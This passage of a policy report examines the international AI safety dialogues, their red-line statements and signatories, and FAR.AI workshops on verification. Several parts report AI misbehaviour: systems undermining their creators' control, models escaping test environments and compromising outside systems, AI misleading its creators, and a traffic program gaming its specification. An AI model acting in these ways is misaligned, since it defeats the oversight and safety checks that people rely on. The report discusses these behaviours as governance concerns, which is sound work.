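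FAR.AI dates the Oxford meeting to 31 October, but a citation in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, gives 18–20 October. The later date is probably when the organisers released the statement. The release came just before the British government's AI Safety Summit, when politicians were most likely to notice it.

The Oxford participants wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe. In CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, Bengio asked developers to do this before training and deploying a system, and Russell said flatly that a company should not build a system it cannot prove safe.

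The participants in Beijing were more specific. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* contains five prohibitions. AI systems must not be able to replicate or upgrade themselves unless people expressly agree and help, and building other systems at least as capable counts as replication. They must not unduly increase their own power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, or mislead their creators about how likely they are to cross one of the other lines.

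Some of these rules would be easier to enforce than others. An inspector could test whether a system can copy itself to another computer. It is much harder to test whether a system has "unduly" increased its power, because an AI that manages a company's investments is supposed to gain some influence. Vague wording probably made it easier for people from different countries to agree, but whoever applies the rule still has to make the hard decisions.

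The Venice proposals relied on the Beijing ones. Developers would have to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines like those agreed in March. Countries could refuse market access to developers that did not comply, according to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. National safety authorities would also agree on how to register models, report incidents and respond to emergencies. Al-Sibai, in *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*, found the signatories detailed about remedies but "relatively vague" about the risks. That is fair if the Venice text is read alone, but the same group had described the dangers more precisely six months earlier.

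By the Shanghai meeting, the signatories saw loss of control as partly a current problem. They wrote that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them, and gave examples. They again asked for red lines, this time with an international body to coordinate standards and checks.

The London text dealt mainly with misuse by people. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the participants drafted and signed it during the three days. They forecast that within a year, groups or individuals with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states. They wanted governments and developers to agree, in a legal compact, on levels of ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release. They also asked for compulsory screening of orders for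 synthetic DNA and similar material. The full text, which Tsinghua University (2026) published in English and Chinese, says the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate.

The change of subject makes political sense because neither government wants criminals to be able to shut down its hospitals, and each can work to prevent this even if it has little trust in the other. Limits on the most capable systems are harder to agree on, because each country might suspect the other of secretly ignoring them. Outsiders will be able to check the forecast in April 2027, which is unusual for such statements.

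### Who signed, and who heard about it

The four conveners and the organisers presumably chose the guests. They do not seem to have announced a confidentiality rule, and they have published the statements but not the discussions. The lists of signatories are the best public record of who took part.

*International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists 20 people for Oxford, 25 for Beijing and 33 for Venice, including three to five of the organisers' own staff each time. Four of the Oxford signatories worked in China, compared with 13 at the Beijing meeting and 12 at the Venice one. The series therefore became more balanced after Oxford, where most of the signatories came from the West.

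The series also kept inviting many of the same people. Twelve of the 25 Beijing signatories had already signed in Oxford, and 19 of the 33 in Venice had signed at least one of the earlier statements. Repeat guests can build on what they agreed before, and people from rival countries may need several meetings to trust one another. But outsiders learn less from a repeat signature, such as Bengio's third, than from a first one.

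The most informative signatories are probably those whose employers might one day want to build a system that crosses a red line. In Beijing these included Zhang Peng, who runs the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Zhipu's chief scientist and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice. Zhang and Li did not, but they may not have been there. Nobody listed as working for OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed any of the first three statements.

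The organisers also used the meetings to reach officials. In Beijing the scientists spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, FAR.AI's account of the meeting, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". That is the organisers' description, and expressing enthusiasm does not commit officials to anything. The scientists were still asking for red lines in Shanghai 16 months later.

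The Shanghai dialogue is hard to separate from the events around it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio, met the city's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, on 24 July, during the dialogue. But the Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) presents him as a guest of the World AI Conference, a much larger event that opened that week, so he might have had the same meeting without the dialogue.

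Some signatories could act through their own jobs. Kwok-Yan Lam, who signed in Beijing and Venice, runs Singapore's national AI safety institute. In July 2026 the institute published its own joint text with a list of contributors, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Lam may have found contributors or ideas through the dialogues, but Singapore also had its own reasons to bring researchers together.

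### A paper by researchers who had already converged

On 19 April 2024, a month after the Beijing dialogue, FAR.AI held a workshop in Berkeley on "Guaranteed Safe AI", a family of approaches that aim to give quantitative guarantees about a system's safety instead of relying only on tests. According to *Past Events*, the guests were leading scientists who had "independently converged" on these ideas. The workshop led to a position paper by Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and others.

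The approach requires a mathematical model of the world that the AI system affects, a precise specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification within that model. The verifier might produce a formal proof or a limit on the probability of harm. Engineers already use similar methods for some aircraft and railway software.

A guarantee of this kind is only as good as the model and the specification. The traffic program in Steinhardt's talk blocked a slip road to raise the average speed, and a verifier could have confirmed that it met its specification. Supporters can reply that a written specification at least lets other people look for such mistakes, which they can't do when a system's aims are implicit in its training.

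Judging by FAR.AI's description, the workshop helped guests who already held similar views state common principles under one name, Guaranteed Safe AI. The name was still in use a few months later, when the Vienna Alignment Workshop that July included it among its themes. Researchers who disagreed could also respond to one paper instead of several separate proposals. These results are useful, but they tell us little about whether private meetings interest new people in AI safety.

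### Two workshops in 2026

FAR.AI ran two more closed or specialised workshops in 2026, which aimed at joint research projects and had no common statement planned. On 17 May it held one in San Francisco with the Center for AI Safety on assurance and verification of AI development, meaning how one party can check another's claims about an AI system, such as how a company trained it. The scientists in Venice had asked for this research because countries are unlikely to accept limits on AI that they can't check.

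Verification depends heavily on secure hardware and cryptography, so the organisers invited specialists in both, along with computer security and machine learning researchers, people who build such systems, and funders. They held the workshop alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a major security conference, much as the Alignment Workshops are held alongside machine learning conferences. A cryptographer might enjoy the problem for its own sake without having to form an opinion about AI takeover. This could make recruitment easier than it was for Arkose, whose callers usually began with the reasons to worry about AI.

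The aim was to identify promising technical approaches and "spark concrete collaborations". According to its *News*, FAR.AI published a recap on 31 May about the technical foundations for verifying AI systems from training to deployment. Two weeks after a meeting, a recap can show what people discussed, but it is too soon to know whether they will work together. Having funders there may help, since a promising pair of researchers could discuss money on the spot.

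The other workshop, planned for 28 September in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was closer to ordinary field-building. FAR.AI organised it with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. The announcement, *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop*, invited professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students from Harvard, MIT and other universities. People could apply, but the organisers decided who came. Participants were to follow the Chatham House rule, and everything was off the record for the press.

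The organisers wanted to show academics specific open problems, connect them with safety researchers and start a recurring meeting. They hoped to involve economists and political scientists as well as computer scientists. This brought back the original purpose of the Alignment Workshops. A local meeting has advantages over a large international one, because professors and students from the same city can keep meeting without a travel budget, and a student who becomes interested may find a supervisor there. FAR.AI does not seem to have published any results yet, though new research projects would take at least months to appear.

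### What the signatures are worth

A signed text gives outsiders more information than most private outreach. Li Hang signed the Beijing red lines, so a journalist could ask him about them if ByteDance built a self-improving system. In December 2024, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, co-hosted a closed workshop in Singapore for more than 20 specialists. The organisers published a summary, but *Concordia AI and AI Verify Foundation AI Safety and Risk Management Workshop* warns readers not to treat it as the participants' endorsement, and nobody can tell from it who agreed with which point.

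The statement's date also lets outsiders compare what the signatories asked for in March 2024 with what governments and companies did afterwards. By October 2026, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), AI models had got out of poorly secured test environments and compromised outside systems. Whether any of them crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks depends on how much harm they caused, but the scientists had at least identified the danger early.

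Signatures are much weaker evidence that a meeting changed anyone's mind. Bengio and Hinton had both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk months before the first dialogue. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has long studied existential risk, told Silicon UK that he had found "remarkable agreement" in Beijing. Agreement between Chinese and Western experts is useful to know about because many people assume the two sides want different things. But organisers who invite people already worried about AI should expect them to agree. Ord had been a guest in Puerto Rico nine years earlier.

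The text also doesn't show disagreement. If 30 people attend and 25 sign, the published list looks the same as if only 25 people had attended and all had signed. The organisers could solve this by publishing the number who declined. They could also ask guests to rate the draft privately on arrival and again before they leave, to see whether the meeting changed their views. The signatures alone would not show, for example, that most of the Chinese company heads had opposed a limit on self-improvement on the first morning and accepted it on the second afternoon.

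Organisers can also collect signatures without a closed meeting. In October 2026 around 400 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter calling for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Hinton and Bengio signed again. Yann LeCun, who shared their Turing Award, did not. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures rather than signs of an existential risk. If a small private meeting led LeCun to sign even a much milder text, that would be better evidence of persuasion than another statement from Hinton and Bengio.
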